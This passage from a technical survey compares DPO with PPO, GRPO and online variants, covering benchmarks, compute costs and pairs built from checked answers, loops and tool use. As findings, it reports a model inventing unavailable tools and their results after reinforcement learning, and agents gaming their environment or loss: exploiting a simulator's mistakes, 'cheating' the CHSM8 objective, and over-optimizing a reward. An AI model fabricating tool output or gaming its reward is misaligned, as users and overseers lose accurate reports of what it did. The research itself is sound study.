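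The second task was to summarize Reddit posts with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, PPO lost much more quality than DPO. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. They agreed with GPT-4 on 67% of these judgements and with each other on 65%.

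The third task was dialogue, with Pythia 2.8B and a public Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations. DPO matched or beat a method that needs much more computation because it generates 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. Among the methods that need little computation, only DPO produced answers that beat the human-preferred responses in the test data. But this experiment had no working PPO baseline. The researchers tried a PPO model that another group had released, could not get it to outperform the base Pythia model, and used the best-of-128 method as a rough substitute for PPO.

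The two summarization models also summarized news articles, which neither had trained on. The DPO model's summaries won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and the PPO model's won 26%.

The evidence that DPO beats PPO on human preferences came from one summarization experiment at one model size. The researchers barely tuned beta, so DPO might have done better with more tuning. The experiment did not show how much better PPO would do with an improved implementation.

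### Stronger PPO baselines

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found that implementation details could determine whether PPO improved a model or harmed it. They trained Code Llama, a programming model with 34 billion parameters, on APPS, a collection of programming problems with test cases. After SFT, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. A basic version of PPO cut this to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages within each batch raised it to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy to 44.4%.

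They compared this tuned PPO with offline DPO and with iterative DPO, in which the model answers the prompts again after each round and a reward model or test suite labels the new answers:

| Task and measure | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | not reported | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems solved | 3.9% | not reported | 3.7% | 9.1% |
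| CodeContests, harder problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| SafeRLHF, safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |

The SafeRLHF rows are for Llama 2 7B, trained on questions for which annotators judged safety and helpfulness separately. Iterative DPO was as safe as PPO but much less helpful. On general dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to offline DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. With iterative DPO, the gap narrowed to 36% for PPO and 28% for DPO.

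DPO scored zero on CodeContests because the run collapsed and the model wrote meaningless fragments of code, so the score is weak evidence of the best DPO can do. The DPO pairs for that task were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, whereas PPO learned from programs the model had just written. On APPS, iterative DPO also used solutions from the dataset whenever the model had found none itself. The code results therefore don't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data's source.

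The source of the preference data has its own effect on DPO's results. Xu and colleagues applied offline DPO to a model that had not been trained on SafeRLHF data, and 55.4% of its answers were safe. When they first fine-tuned the model on safe answers from that dataset, the rate rose to 71.8%.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on the same labelled pairs. Both started from Tülu 2 13B, which had been through SFT but no preference training. Averaged over five datasets, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO overall. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came entirely from one dataset of chatbot users' votes; training on it with DPO had made the model much less safe.

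The dataset affected scores far more than the algorithm did. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. The starting model scored 56.8, so training on some datasets made it worse. PPO scored slightly higher than DPO on all five datasets in the direct comparison. The same PPO setup scored 62.2 in that comparison and 61.7 in a separate timing experiment.

### Fresh answers and stored answers

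PPO differs from offline DPO in its loss, its use of a separate reward model, and its training on answers newly written by the policy. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of new answers by using the same loss online and offline. The loss was IPO, the DPO variant with a fixed target margin, and the policy had 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled the original pairs in place of human judges. Offline runs trained on those labels directly. In online runs, the policy wrote new answers, and a smaller preference model, trained on the same labels, picked the better one. Both settings had the same amount of labelled data.

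Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The researchers tried a range of settings for the offline runs but not for the online runs, so poor tuning of the offline runs does not explain the gap.

They then tested several possible causes, including that online training covers a wider range of answers. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new model on them offline. This hardly helped, except on a dataset of chatbot comparisons. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Online training helps because each answer comes from roughly the current version of the model. Light shuffling did no harm, so the answers can come from a slightly earlier version.

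Better answers did not close the gap between online and offline training either. When both answers in each pair came from the finished online model, which had a high win rate, the offline model improved only slightly on its starting point. Including at least one answer from the starting model worked better than widening the contrast between the two answers. This conflicts with the theory behind Olmo 3's training data, that the difference in quality between the answers matters more than where they came from, though Tang and colleagues used much smaller models and a different loss. Larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between online and offline training only slowly.

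### How well implicit rewards generalize

In the same experiments, Tang and colleagues tested whether a trained policy can replace a reward model. An offline policy's log-ratios rank any two answers, so they compared these rankings with those of a separate preference model of the same size. The separate model was clearly more accurate on answers from the online runs, although its accuracy also fell as those answers moved steadily away from the training data. The policies could not rank their own answers significantly better than chance.

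The comparison slightly favours the separate model because it receives both answers as input together, whereas a policy scores each one alone. Tang and colleagues suggest that predicting a preference through two likelihoods is also harder to learn. They used IPO, so the exact accuracies may not carry over to DPO.

Policies that ranked answers more accurately also did not necessarily write better ones. Offline policies ranked 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly and online policies about half or fewer, but the online policies wrote better answers. Among offline runs, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate. A developer who needs to score new answers is therefore safer using a separate reward model.

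### Online and semi-online DPO

The DPO loss can train on fresh answers too. One cycle of online DPO works as follows:

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model or a checking program scores them.
3. The software forms a pair. In mathematics it can draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and in open-ended chat it can take the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. If all answers to a mathematics problem are correct or all are wrong, it skips the problem.
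4. The ordinary DPO loss updates the policy.
5. After $s$ updates, the software copies the new weights to the machines that generate answers.

Training is fully online at $s = 1$, offline if new weights are never copied to the generator, and semi-online in between. At $s = 100$, the generating machines can work in parallel for 100 updates without waiting for new weights. The reference model can stay fixed or change along with the generator.

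Online DPO is more complex than the original DPO because it has to score new answers. This requires a reward model, which the original avoids, unless a program can check the answers. Neither version needs a value function.

### DPO against GRPO at different degrees of freshness

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied $s$ and compared the results with GRPO. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. For mathematics they used competition problems and a program that checks final answers. For chat they used 1,000 real user prompts and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The mathematics columns below give accuracy over 50 samples per problem. The chat columns give the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. A different version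 of GPT-4 judged each benchmark.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | not reported | not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
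| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved the post-trained model on every measure, and training on answers from more recent versions of the model improved it further. In mathematics, the semi-online, online and GRPO results are too close to separate, with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.3 points on Math500. Updating the model that generates the answers once every 100 training updates was enough to reach this level. In chat, neither online DPO nor GRPO was clearly better, since online DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 but lower on Arena-Hard.

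The comparison with offline DPO is harder to interpret. In mathematics, the semi-online and online runs updated the reference model and the offline run did not, so the runs differed in more than how recently their answers were generated. In chat, the reference model stayed fixed in every run and the gap was still large. But the chat runs lasted up to 1,500 steps with 32 prompts each, or about 48 passes over the 1,000 prompts. Online DPO could train on new answers in every pass, while offline DPO reused the starting model's answers. A larger offline dataset might have narrowed the gap.

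Lanchantin and colleagues often saw online DPO training suddenly diverge. Raising AdamW's constant $\epsilon$ from its usual $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ made this less common on mathematics. With a fixed reference model, mathematics answers could collapse to very short ones, probably because short answers were more often correct early in training. The reward model for chat instead pushed answers to become longer.

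Gains also did not carry over between chat and math. Online DPO on chat alone cut the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both chat and math prompts gave a Math500 score of 57.3 and raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 32.0 to 65.6, with GPT-4o as the judge. Developers who apply DPO to a capable model therefore have to include prompts for the abilities they want it to keep.

### The loss, the samples or the reward

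GRPO and DPO look very different on paper, but with right-or-wrong rewards their gradients have much in common. Suppose $m$ of $K$ answers to a problem are correct. Let $\bar g_+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct answers and $\bar g_-$ the average over the wrong ones. If one ignores clipping and treats each answer as a whole, GRPO moves the weights along

$$\frac{\sqrt{m(K-m)}}{K}\,\big(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\big)$$

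as *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) similarly rewrites GRPO's objective as a contrast over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. DPO moves the weights along $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,(g_c - g_r)$, where $\Delta$ is the margin. Both raise correct answers and lower incorrect ones, and only the weights in front differ.

When GRPO samples eight answers to a problem, it gives the problem a weight of 0.33 if one answer is correct, 0.43 if two are and 0.50 if four are. The weight is greatest for problems the model solves half the time. DPO's weight for a pair of answers shrinks as the margin between them grows and does not depend on the success rate.

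*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) argues that this difference rules out a strict equivalence. If a group contains only two answers, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, their GRPO advantages differ by 2.0. Adding two worse answers to the group reduces that gap to about 0.9. In DPO, a pair's weight does not depend on the other answers in the batch.

If GRPO learns mainly from the contrast between answers, it should work with very small groups. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes a paper, "It Takes Two", in which groups of two matched or beat groups of 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. Lanchantin and colleagues found some benefit from larger groups, with Math500 scores of 55.7 for groups of four, 58.1 for eight and 57.6 for twelve. Small groups also waste more prompts, because their answers are more likely to be all correct or all incorrect, which leaves no contrast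 to learn from. If the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, a group of two includes both correct and incorrect answers in 38% of cases, compared with 90% for a group of eight.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tested the loss more directly. With fresh answers, averaging the DPO loss over every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer made no substantial difference in mathematics, and neither did adding a GRPO term. Tang and colleagues held the loss fixed and found that freshness had a large effect. Together, these results indicate that most of the gap between offline DPO and reinforcement learning comes from the samples. A later section on controlled experiments covers the stronger claim that online DPO reduces to imitating the chosen answers.

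The reward signal has a smaller effect overall but a large one in mathematics. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, PPO's average score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 53% to 58%. Using GSM8K's training questions as prompts raised accuracy to 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model. Offline DPO could not have used those prompts because they had no preference labels, but online DPO with the same reward model could have.

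### Comparisons from 2026

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran eight algorithms in one codebase on already post-trained Qwen 2.5 models. The DPO pairs came from the models' own answers to GSM8K's training problems, and SFT used the dataset's solutions. These are the accuracies on GSM8K's test problems:

| Parameters | Starting model | SFT | DPO | GRPO variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
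| 0.5 billion | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 32.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 58.0 |
| 7 billion | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 | not run |

Reinforcement learning scored 8.9 points higher than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and slightly lower at 0.5 billion. Li did not test reinforcement learning at 7 billion, the size that matters most for capable models. At that size, supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's solutions added almost nothing, while DPO on pairs of the model's own answers added 8 points.

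Formatting explains part of these differences. The scoring accepted only answers in a fixed format, and the starting model with 3 billion parameters scored 10.7%, compared with 62.9% under more lenient scoring. At 7 billion, strict scoring lowered the SFT model's measured accuracy by 3.9 points. On MATH, a harder benchmark, five methods at 1.5 billion parameters scored within about half a point of one another, and reinforcement learning no longer led. Its advantage on GSM8K may therefore come more from learning the format than from better reasoning.

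Li also compared 20 versions of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters with five seeds each. None was significantly better than the original after correction for multiple comparisons. This agrees with the other evidence that changing the loss helps much less than changing the data.

Offline training can also outperform online reinforcement learning. *SAGA* (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to write grammatical Icelandic, using a parser to compute the reward. An offline variant of DPO scored 0.768 on held-out prompts, compared with 0.623 for GRPO. GRPO's reward had reached about 0.67 during training, and the paper interprets its lower held-out score as over-optimization. The model was small and the reward narrow, but the result shows that generating new answers during training doesn't guarantee a better model.

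### Computing time

Ivison and colleagues report that DPO on about 61,000 pairs took 9 hours for a 13-billion-parameter model. PPO took three days, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model. If the machines were the same size, PPO used about nine times as much computation in total. Generating answers took more than 95% of PPO's training time.

PPO can be trained faster with some loss of quality. When Ivison and colleagues generated answers in batches eight times as large, training time fell from 60 hours to 12 and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. That left PPO with almost no advantage over DPO, which had scored 61.0 on the same data with nearly the same training time.

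*SAGA* gives 4.8 hours for GRPO and an estimated 0.19 hours for the offline method, a ratio of about 25. Such ratios depend heavily on answer length, group size and the software that generates the answers.

DPO still takes more compute than SFT. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates that three passes over the data on a single graphics processor take 11.0 hours for SFT and 32.6 for DPO. This is roughly the difference one would expect, because SFT runs one answer per example forwards and backwards through the model, while DPO does this for two answers and also runs both forwards through the reference model. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, SFT needs the equivalent of 3 forward passes per example and DPO needs 8. Computing the reference log-probabilities once and storing them reduces the DPO figure to 6 for each later pass over the data.

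### How many pairs are enough

The datasets that Ivison and colleagues compared include three that they used at two sizes:

| Dataset | Score with 60,908 pairs | Score with more pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 56.7 | 57.8 (500,000) |
| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 58.1 (158,530) |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 59.2 (180,099) |

Training on three to eight times as many pairs raised the score by about one point at most. Training on HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs gave a score of 58.0, slightly higher than training on half a million pairs from Stack Exchange. HelpSteer's labels come from separate ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, which seem to give better labels than votes on a website.

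A few thousand good pairs can therefore be useful, but they may not deliver the full gain. Training on all 60,908 UltraFeedback pairs gave a score of 61.0, while training on subsets of 10,000, each limited to answers from strong, middling or weak models, gave scores between 57.3 and 58.1. Each run made three passes over its data, so the runs on smaller sets also had fewer updates. Training longer on those sets might have recovered part of the difference or made the model worse.

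Another approach is to keep only the useful pairs from a large dataset. Wu and colleagues selected pairs by implicit reward gap, and Razin and colleagues by the similarity of the two answers. Both methods can save training time and improve the model, but they require complete, labelled pairs, so they don't reduce the number of labels needed. Selecting by implicit reward gap also requires some DPO training first, because the gap is zero for every pair when training starts.

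A comparison of computing requirements should also include the work of making the preference pairs. Suppose a team samples five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, scores them all and keeps one pair per prompt. It has generated and scored 300,000 answers before DPO begins, as many as GRPO with groups of five would in one pass over the prompts. With DPO, however, the team can reuse the pairs. Ten runs with different values of beta need no further answers, whereas ten GRPO runs generate 3 million. A team that uses a public dataset doesn't need to generate or label any answers itself, because someone else has already done that work.

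### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A comparison between two methods is fair only if both start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts and source of labels. If one learns from human preferences and the other from a perfect test suite, the result reflects differences in the labels as well as the algorithms. PPO's reward model should therefore train on the same preference pairs as DPO, as in the experiments by Ivison and colleagues.

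Testing the effect of training on answers freshly sampled from the current model requires the online and offline runs to use the same loss, scorer and rule for updating the reference model. The offline run should also have as many distinct answers as the online run. To compare losses, both methods should train on equally fresh answers and sample the same number per prompt, because a method that samples eight answers and discards six still uses the compute needed to generate all eight.

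Comparisons of DPO and PPO should set aside separate compute for tuning. PPO's score on introductory programming problems ranged from 18.0% to 44.4% depending on its settings, a wider spread than most differences between algorithms. Both methods should get the same number of trial runs, the same rule for choosing a checkpoint on held-out prompts, and several seeds.

The total cost should include generating and labelling the pairs, training any reward model, the trial runs and the final run. This total is worth reporting both with and without the cost of the data, because a team that already has a suitable dataset faces a different choice from one that has to create it. Quality should be reported at several levels of total cost, since a method that is ahead after 9 hours may be behind after 80.

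## Training on pairs that record correctness or failure instead of preference

The DPO loss needs a prompt and two ranked answers. The ranking can come from a human annotator, but it can also come from a program that checks final answers, a list of known failures, or a label that fits only one of the answers. Rankings from these other sources cost little, and a developer can produce them from the model's own output. They also change what the model learns, because a checker marks an answer only as correct or incorrect, with no degrees in between.

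### What the implicit reward means without annotators

With human labels, the gap in implicit reward between two answers estimates how many people prefer one to the other. A checker always ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, and no finite gap fits labels that always agree (see the section on stability). The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how much better the chosen answer is.

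Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) typically gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Under the KL-penalized objective, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 at a beta of 0.1. A model that was right 20% of the time would be right 99.98% of the time, and one that was right once in a million attempts would be right 2% of the time. In theory, then, the same objective can make known solutions reliable and rare ones much more likely. In practice, DPO can directly raise the probability of a rare solution only if someone has found one to put in a pair.

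The loss also doesn't separate correctness from other differences between the two groups of answers. Suppose 60% of the correct solutions put the final answer in a box and only 20% of the wrong ones do. Among pairs in which just one solution has a box, the boxed solution is chosen six times as often as it is rejected (0.6 × 0.8 against 0.4 × 0.2). A model that could use only this cue would learn a reward of log 6, or about 1.8, for boxing the answer. Real models can use many other cues, but ones like this are easy to learn, especially when different models wrote the chosen and rejected answers.

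### Building pairs from one mathematics problem

Suppose a shop sells three pens for $2 and the question is what 12 pens cost. The model writes eight solutions, and a program extracts the last number from each and compares it with 8. If three solutions are right and five are wrong, they form 3 × 5 = 15 pairs of one right and one wrong solution. Using all of them would give this problem more weight than a problem with only one right solution, which yields seven pairs. Drawing one pair per problem gives both the same weight.

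In Schmid's practical guide, *How to align open LLMs in 2025*, the fine-tuned model writes the answers and a rule checks them. The pairs therefore start on-policy, and no reward model takes up memory during training.

If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, the problem yields no pair. With a success rate of $p$ and $n$ samples, the chance of getting both kinds is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

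If a model solves a problem 98% of the time, the chance of sampling both a correct and an incorrect solution is 15% with eight samples and 73% with 64. The chances are the same if it solves the problem 2% of the time. A strong model therefore produces few pairs from easy problems, and its developers need harder problems or many more samples. When every sample is wrong, they can take a correct solution from a textbook or a stronger model, which makes the chosen answer off-policy. If all are correct, they can rank the solutions by something else, such as length, but the pair then no longer records correctness.

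Checking only the final answer is also a crude way to judge the steps. A solution with two mistakes that cancel out is marked correct. A solution that begins with "12 ÷ 3 = 4" and continues with "4 × 2 = 6" is marked wrong, and DPO lowers the probability of the correct first step along with the incorrect second one. If the chosen solution opens with exactly the same words, the opposing effects on the probability of those words cancel, and training acts only on what follows.

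*Step-DPO* attributes the "limited benefits" of DPO on long mathematical solutions to this difficulty in locating errors, and compares individual steps instead. In later mathematics experiments by Li and by Lanchantin and colleagues, plain DPO on whole solutions did better than this suggests, though Lanchantin and colleagues found that GRPO with the same checker outperformed offline DPO.

### Checked answers: new solutions or more reliable ones

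Iterative reasoning preference optimization (Pang et al., 2024) was an early method of this kind. It builds pairs from the model's own checked solutions and adds an SFT term to the DPO loss. The trained model then generates the solutions for the next round, so the method is a slow form of semi-online DPO.

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment, compares DPO with imitation at three model sizes. The models were trained to answer questions with the help of Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formal statements can all be true together. To prove a conclusion, the model writes the premises and the negation of the conclusion as formal statements. If Z3 finds a contradiction, and the premises are consistent by themselves, the conclusion follows. But Z3 checks only what the model wrote, so a model that leaves out a premise can get a valid result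 for the wrong problem.

A teacher model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, usually made three attempts at each training problem. The researchers kept an attempt as a chosen response if its answer matched the known one and its Z3 program was a real translation of the problem. The rejected responses were failed attempts and correct answers with weak formal support, so the order records good use of the tool as well as correctness. They first fine-tuned Qwen models on the good attempts and then ran DPO with a beta of 0.1. Each model made four attempts at 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks:

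| Parameters | Training | Average accuracy | All four correct | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | None | 85.6% | 64.1% | 97.0% |
| 4 billion | SFT | 96.0% | 89.2% | 99.5% |
| 4 billion | SFT, then DPO | 97.0% | 91.7% | 99.8% |
| 9 billion | None | 94.8% | 85.8% | 99.4% |
| 9 billion | SFT | 97.2% | 92.3% | 99.7% |
| 9 billion | SFT, then DPO | 97.7% | 93.4% | 99.8% |
| 27 billion | None | 99.1% | 97.7% | 99.8% |
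| 27 billion | SFT | 98.9% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| 27 billion | SFT, then DPO | 99.5% | 98.6% | 100.0% |

Imitation produced most of the improvement in the smallest model. DPO then added 2.5 points to the share of problems with four correct attempts, or 0.8 points if every benchmark has equal weight. In the largest model, imitation slightly reduced consistency, and DPO then raised it above the starting level.

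Hardly any of this came from newly solved problems. At 4 billion parameters, the DPO model solved at least once 25 problems that the SFT model never solved, while the SFT model solved 8 that the DPO model never did. The counts were 13 and 8 at 9 billion, and 7 and 0 at 27 billion. With only four attempts per problem, some of these differences are luck. The larger effect was on problems that the starting model solved only some of the time. The 27-billion-parameter model had 153 of these, and it solved 71.9% of them on all four attempts after DPO, compared with 53.6% after SFT. Some of them would have been solved on all four attempts by chance in a second run, but chance would have helped the SFT model too.

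AR-LSAT, a benchmark of logic problems from a law school admission test, offers evidence on whether the teacher has to be better than the student. The teacher was right on all three attempts for 48.4% of the training problems. Before SFT and DPO, the 27-billion-parameter student was right on all four attempts for 78.5% of the test problems, and the two stages together raised that to 92.0%. However, the teacher and student were scored on different problems, and the teacher's reasoning may have been better than its score because many of its failures were attempts that kept calling Z3 and never finished.

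Ganguly and colleagues also tested whether extra SFT would have worked as well as DPO. They trained another 4-billion-parameter model with extra SFT in place of DPO, using the same amount of compute, and tested both models on 1,000 problems from five hard benchmarks. The extra SFT matched DPO on problems with four correct attempts (44.0% against 43.9%). DPO was ahead on average accuracy (60.3% to 59.1%) and on problems solved at least once (71.8% to 70.0%), but differences of one or two points could be due to chance on a test of this size. So at 4 billion parameters, the gain in reliability didn't depend on rejected answers. The researchers didn't repeat this comparison at 27 billion, where the first round of SFT had failed to help. None of their variants used reinforcement learning with the same checks.

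The harm was small on the measured tasks. Of the problems that the 4-billion-parameter model had always solved before training, it still solved 96.5% on every attempt after DPO, compared with 94.2% after SFT. The DPO models also used fewer tokens. But every benchmark ran through the Z3 interface, so the results don't show how training affected ordinary conversation or coding.

### Tasks with many turns

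An agent that plays a game or uses tools produces a record in which its own moves alternate with replies from the environment. The probability of the whole record is a product of the policy's probabilities for its moves and the environment's probabilities for its replies. The environment's part is the same under the policy and the reference model, so it cancels:

$$\log\frac{P_\theta(h)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(h)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid h_{<t})}$$

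Here $h$ is the record, $a_t$ is the model's move at turn $t$, and $h_{<t}$ is everything before that move. DPO for multi-turn tasks therefore sums log-ratios over only the model's own tokens.

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used this loss to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to gather information. The ten groups of tasks included Twenty Questions, Wordle, Battleship and customer service. The model usually played each training task 20 times. The chosen record was the successful attempt with the fewest turns, and the rejected one was picked at random from attempts that failed or took much longer. A task could therefore yield a pair even when every attempt succeeded. The researchers made only one pair per task because using several caused more likelihood displacement.

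Training began with SFT on 17,181 successful records, followed by DPO with an equally weighted SFT term on 5,260 pairs. Together, the two stages raised the average success rate across the ten groups by 47% relative to its starting value. The skills carried over to some new tasks. Training only on the other groups raised the success rate from 42.25% to 62.25% on a task that involved finding the best of several buttons with random rewards, but it barely helped on Mastermind.

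Scores on six standard benchmarks hardly changed. The largest fall was 0.7 points, on GPQA's science questions, where the standard error was 1.5. The instruction-following score rose from 84.4 to 85.4. Tajwar and colleagues expected online reinforcement learning to work better but didn't have the resources to run it.

Random replies from the environment weaken the theory behind this loss. In the token-by-token derivation, the values cancel because each token fully determines the next state. With random replies, this no longer holds, and the better record may have been lucky. In Minesweeper, for example, the program places the mines after the first move, so the two records in a pair may come from different boards. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that DPO is technically wrong for this game, though they saw no significant effect on performance. The labels also contained some errors. In some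 games another language model played the environment, and in 3 of the 200 successful records the researchers read, the agent had succeeded by exploiting that model's mistakes, such as giving away the answer.

The researchers also tried to avoid wasting samples on tasks that give no useful pairs. They measured how much the number of turns varied between attempts by dividing the standard deviation by the average. A topic that always takes 8 turns scores 0, while one that takes 4 turns half the time and 20 the other half scores 0.67. In Twenty Questions, sampling more often from groups of topics with high scores beat random sampling by 1.4% in average success and 3.3% in pass@4.

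### Repetition loops

Developers can also build pairs around one known failure. Dharma-AI's *Direct Preference Optimization Beyond Chatbots* (2026) covers models that transcribe documents in Brazilian Portuguese. Instead of transcribing, these models sometimes repeat one phrase until something stops them. Before any training, the rate of this failure ranged from less than 1% to more than 33% of documents across the open model families that the company tested. Fine-tuning on correct transcriptions lowered the rate in most families.

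The company then ran DPO on the same documents, with the correct transcription as the chosen answer and the model's own loop as the rejected one. According to Tokenfeed's summary, *ai trained on its own failures it worked*, loops became less common in every model family, by 59.4% on average and 87.6% at best. The average reduction would lower a loop rate of 5% to about 2%.

Rejected answers should help here because correct transcriptions contain no loops, so SFT never trains the model on text in which a loop has already started. The rejected answer consists largely of such text, and DPO lowers its probability directly. However, the published reductions in loops could also come partly from a second round of training on the same documents. More SFT on those documents would be a control for this, and reinforcement learning with a penalty for loops would test the same signal with a different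 method. Counting loops also doesn't measure whether the remaining transcriptions became more accurate.

Liquid AI, a company that makes small language models, reports a similar result from a pipeline that collects 20,000 pairs and trains on them. The share of answers with loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B. Scores on other tests also improved, which the company attributes entirely to the reduction in loops. It says the pairs taught the model nothing new about mathematics or code. If so, the model could already produce the right answers, but loops had kept it from reaching them.

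### Tools that do not exist

It is harder to stop a model from inventing a tool and its output when the tool it needs is missing. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reasoning Trap* that reinforcement learning can make this problem much worse. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tasks that required reasoning and tool calls, then gave it requests it could not fulfil, with either no tools or one irrelevant tool.

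To repair the trained model, they built two kinds of pairs. When the necessary tool was missing, the chosen answer admitted this and the rejected one made up a result. When the tool was available, the chosen answer used it and the rejected one refused. The second kind was meant to stop the model from refusing everything.

| Model | Invention rate, no tools | Invention rate, irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
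|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With an added instruction not to invent tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO reversed a little over 60% of the increase in invented tools, but it also erased almost half of the gains from reinforcement learning on the tool tasks. After DPO, the model was still better at using tools than the original model and more likely to invent them.

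Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing this failure "unavoidably degrades utility". One DPO result can't show that the loss is unavoidable, because a different mix of the two kinds of pairs, or a different beta, might have kept more of the reward. They also compared DPO only with prompting, not with SFT on the honest answers or reinforcement learning with a reward for admitting that a tool is missing. It is therefore unclear whether the loss in ability comes from DPO or from teaching restraint by any method.

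### One chess game with two descriptions

In all the cases so far, the prompt stays fixed and the answers differ. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, does the reverse. CHSM8 is a chess model with 210 million parameters that plays in a style described in words, such as "solid, safe, risk-free chess". Each pair contains the moves $y$ of one real game, once with the game's own description $c^+$ and once with the description of another game, $c^-$:

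$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y \mid c^+) - h_\theta(y \mid c^-)]\big)$$

Since the moves are identical, the preference can depend only on the text. Every game already has a description, so making the pairs requires no sampling, checker or judge.

The standard derivation doesn't cover these pairs, because the normalizing term $\beta\log Z$ cancels only between two answers to the same prompt. When the prompts are two different descriptions, the difference $\beta\,[\log Z(c^+) - \log Z(c^-)]$ remains, and the loss omits it. The implicit reward therefore measures how well a description fits the moves rather than how good the moves are.

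The model can easily cheat here by making the game very unlikely under any wrong description. It did so in early runs with only a weak SFT term, and this lowered its average log-probability for the real moves under the correct description by 0.34 per move and its chess rating by 50 to 145 Elo points. The final recipe therefore uses a stronger SFT term and a KL penalty, and it separately keeps the model's play from changing when no description is given.

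The starting point was an SFT model that already followed descriptions well:

| Measure | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Early queen trades, when asked for them | 53.0% of games | 66.5% of games |
| Pawn moves, when asked to push pawns | 29.0% of moves | 31.9% of moves |
| Queenside castling, when asked for it | 97.3% of castling | 99.7% of castling |
| Elo without a description | 1792 | 1797 |
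| Elo when told to attack at all costs | 1752 | 1647 |

DPO made the model follow descriptions more closely without weakening its ordinary play. Most of the change came from lowering the probability of the rejected examples. On held-out games, the log-probability per move fell from −3.09 to −3.60 when the description was wrong, but only from −2.81 to −2.85 when it was right.

The loss of strength under the attacking prompt is harder to judge. Badanin treats it as a sign that the model follows the instruction, because sacrificing pieces against an accurate chess engine tends to lose, but acknowledges that it could also be bad play. DPO did not increase the number of checks in those games, which favours bad play as the explanation, but it did increase them against a more human-like opponent.

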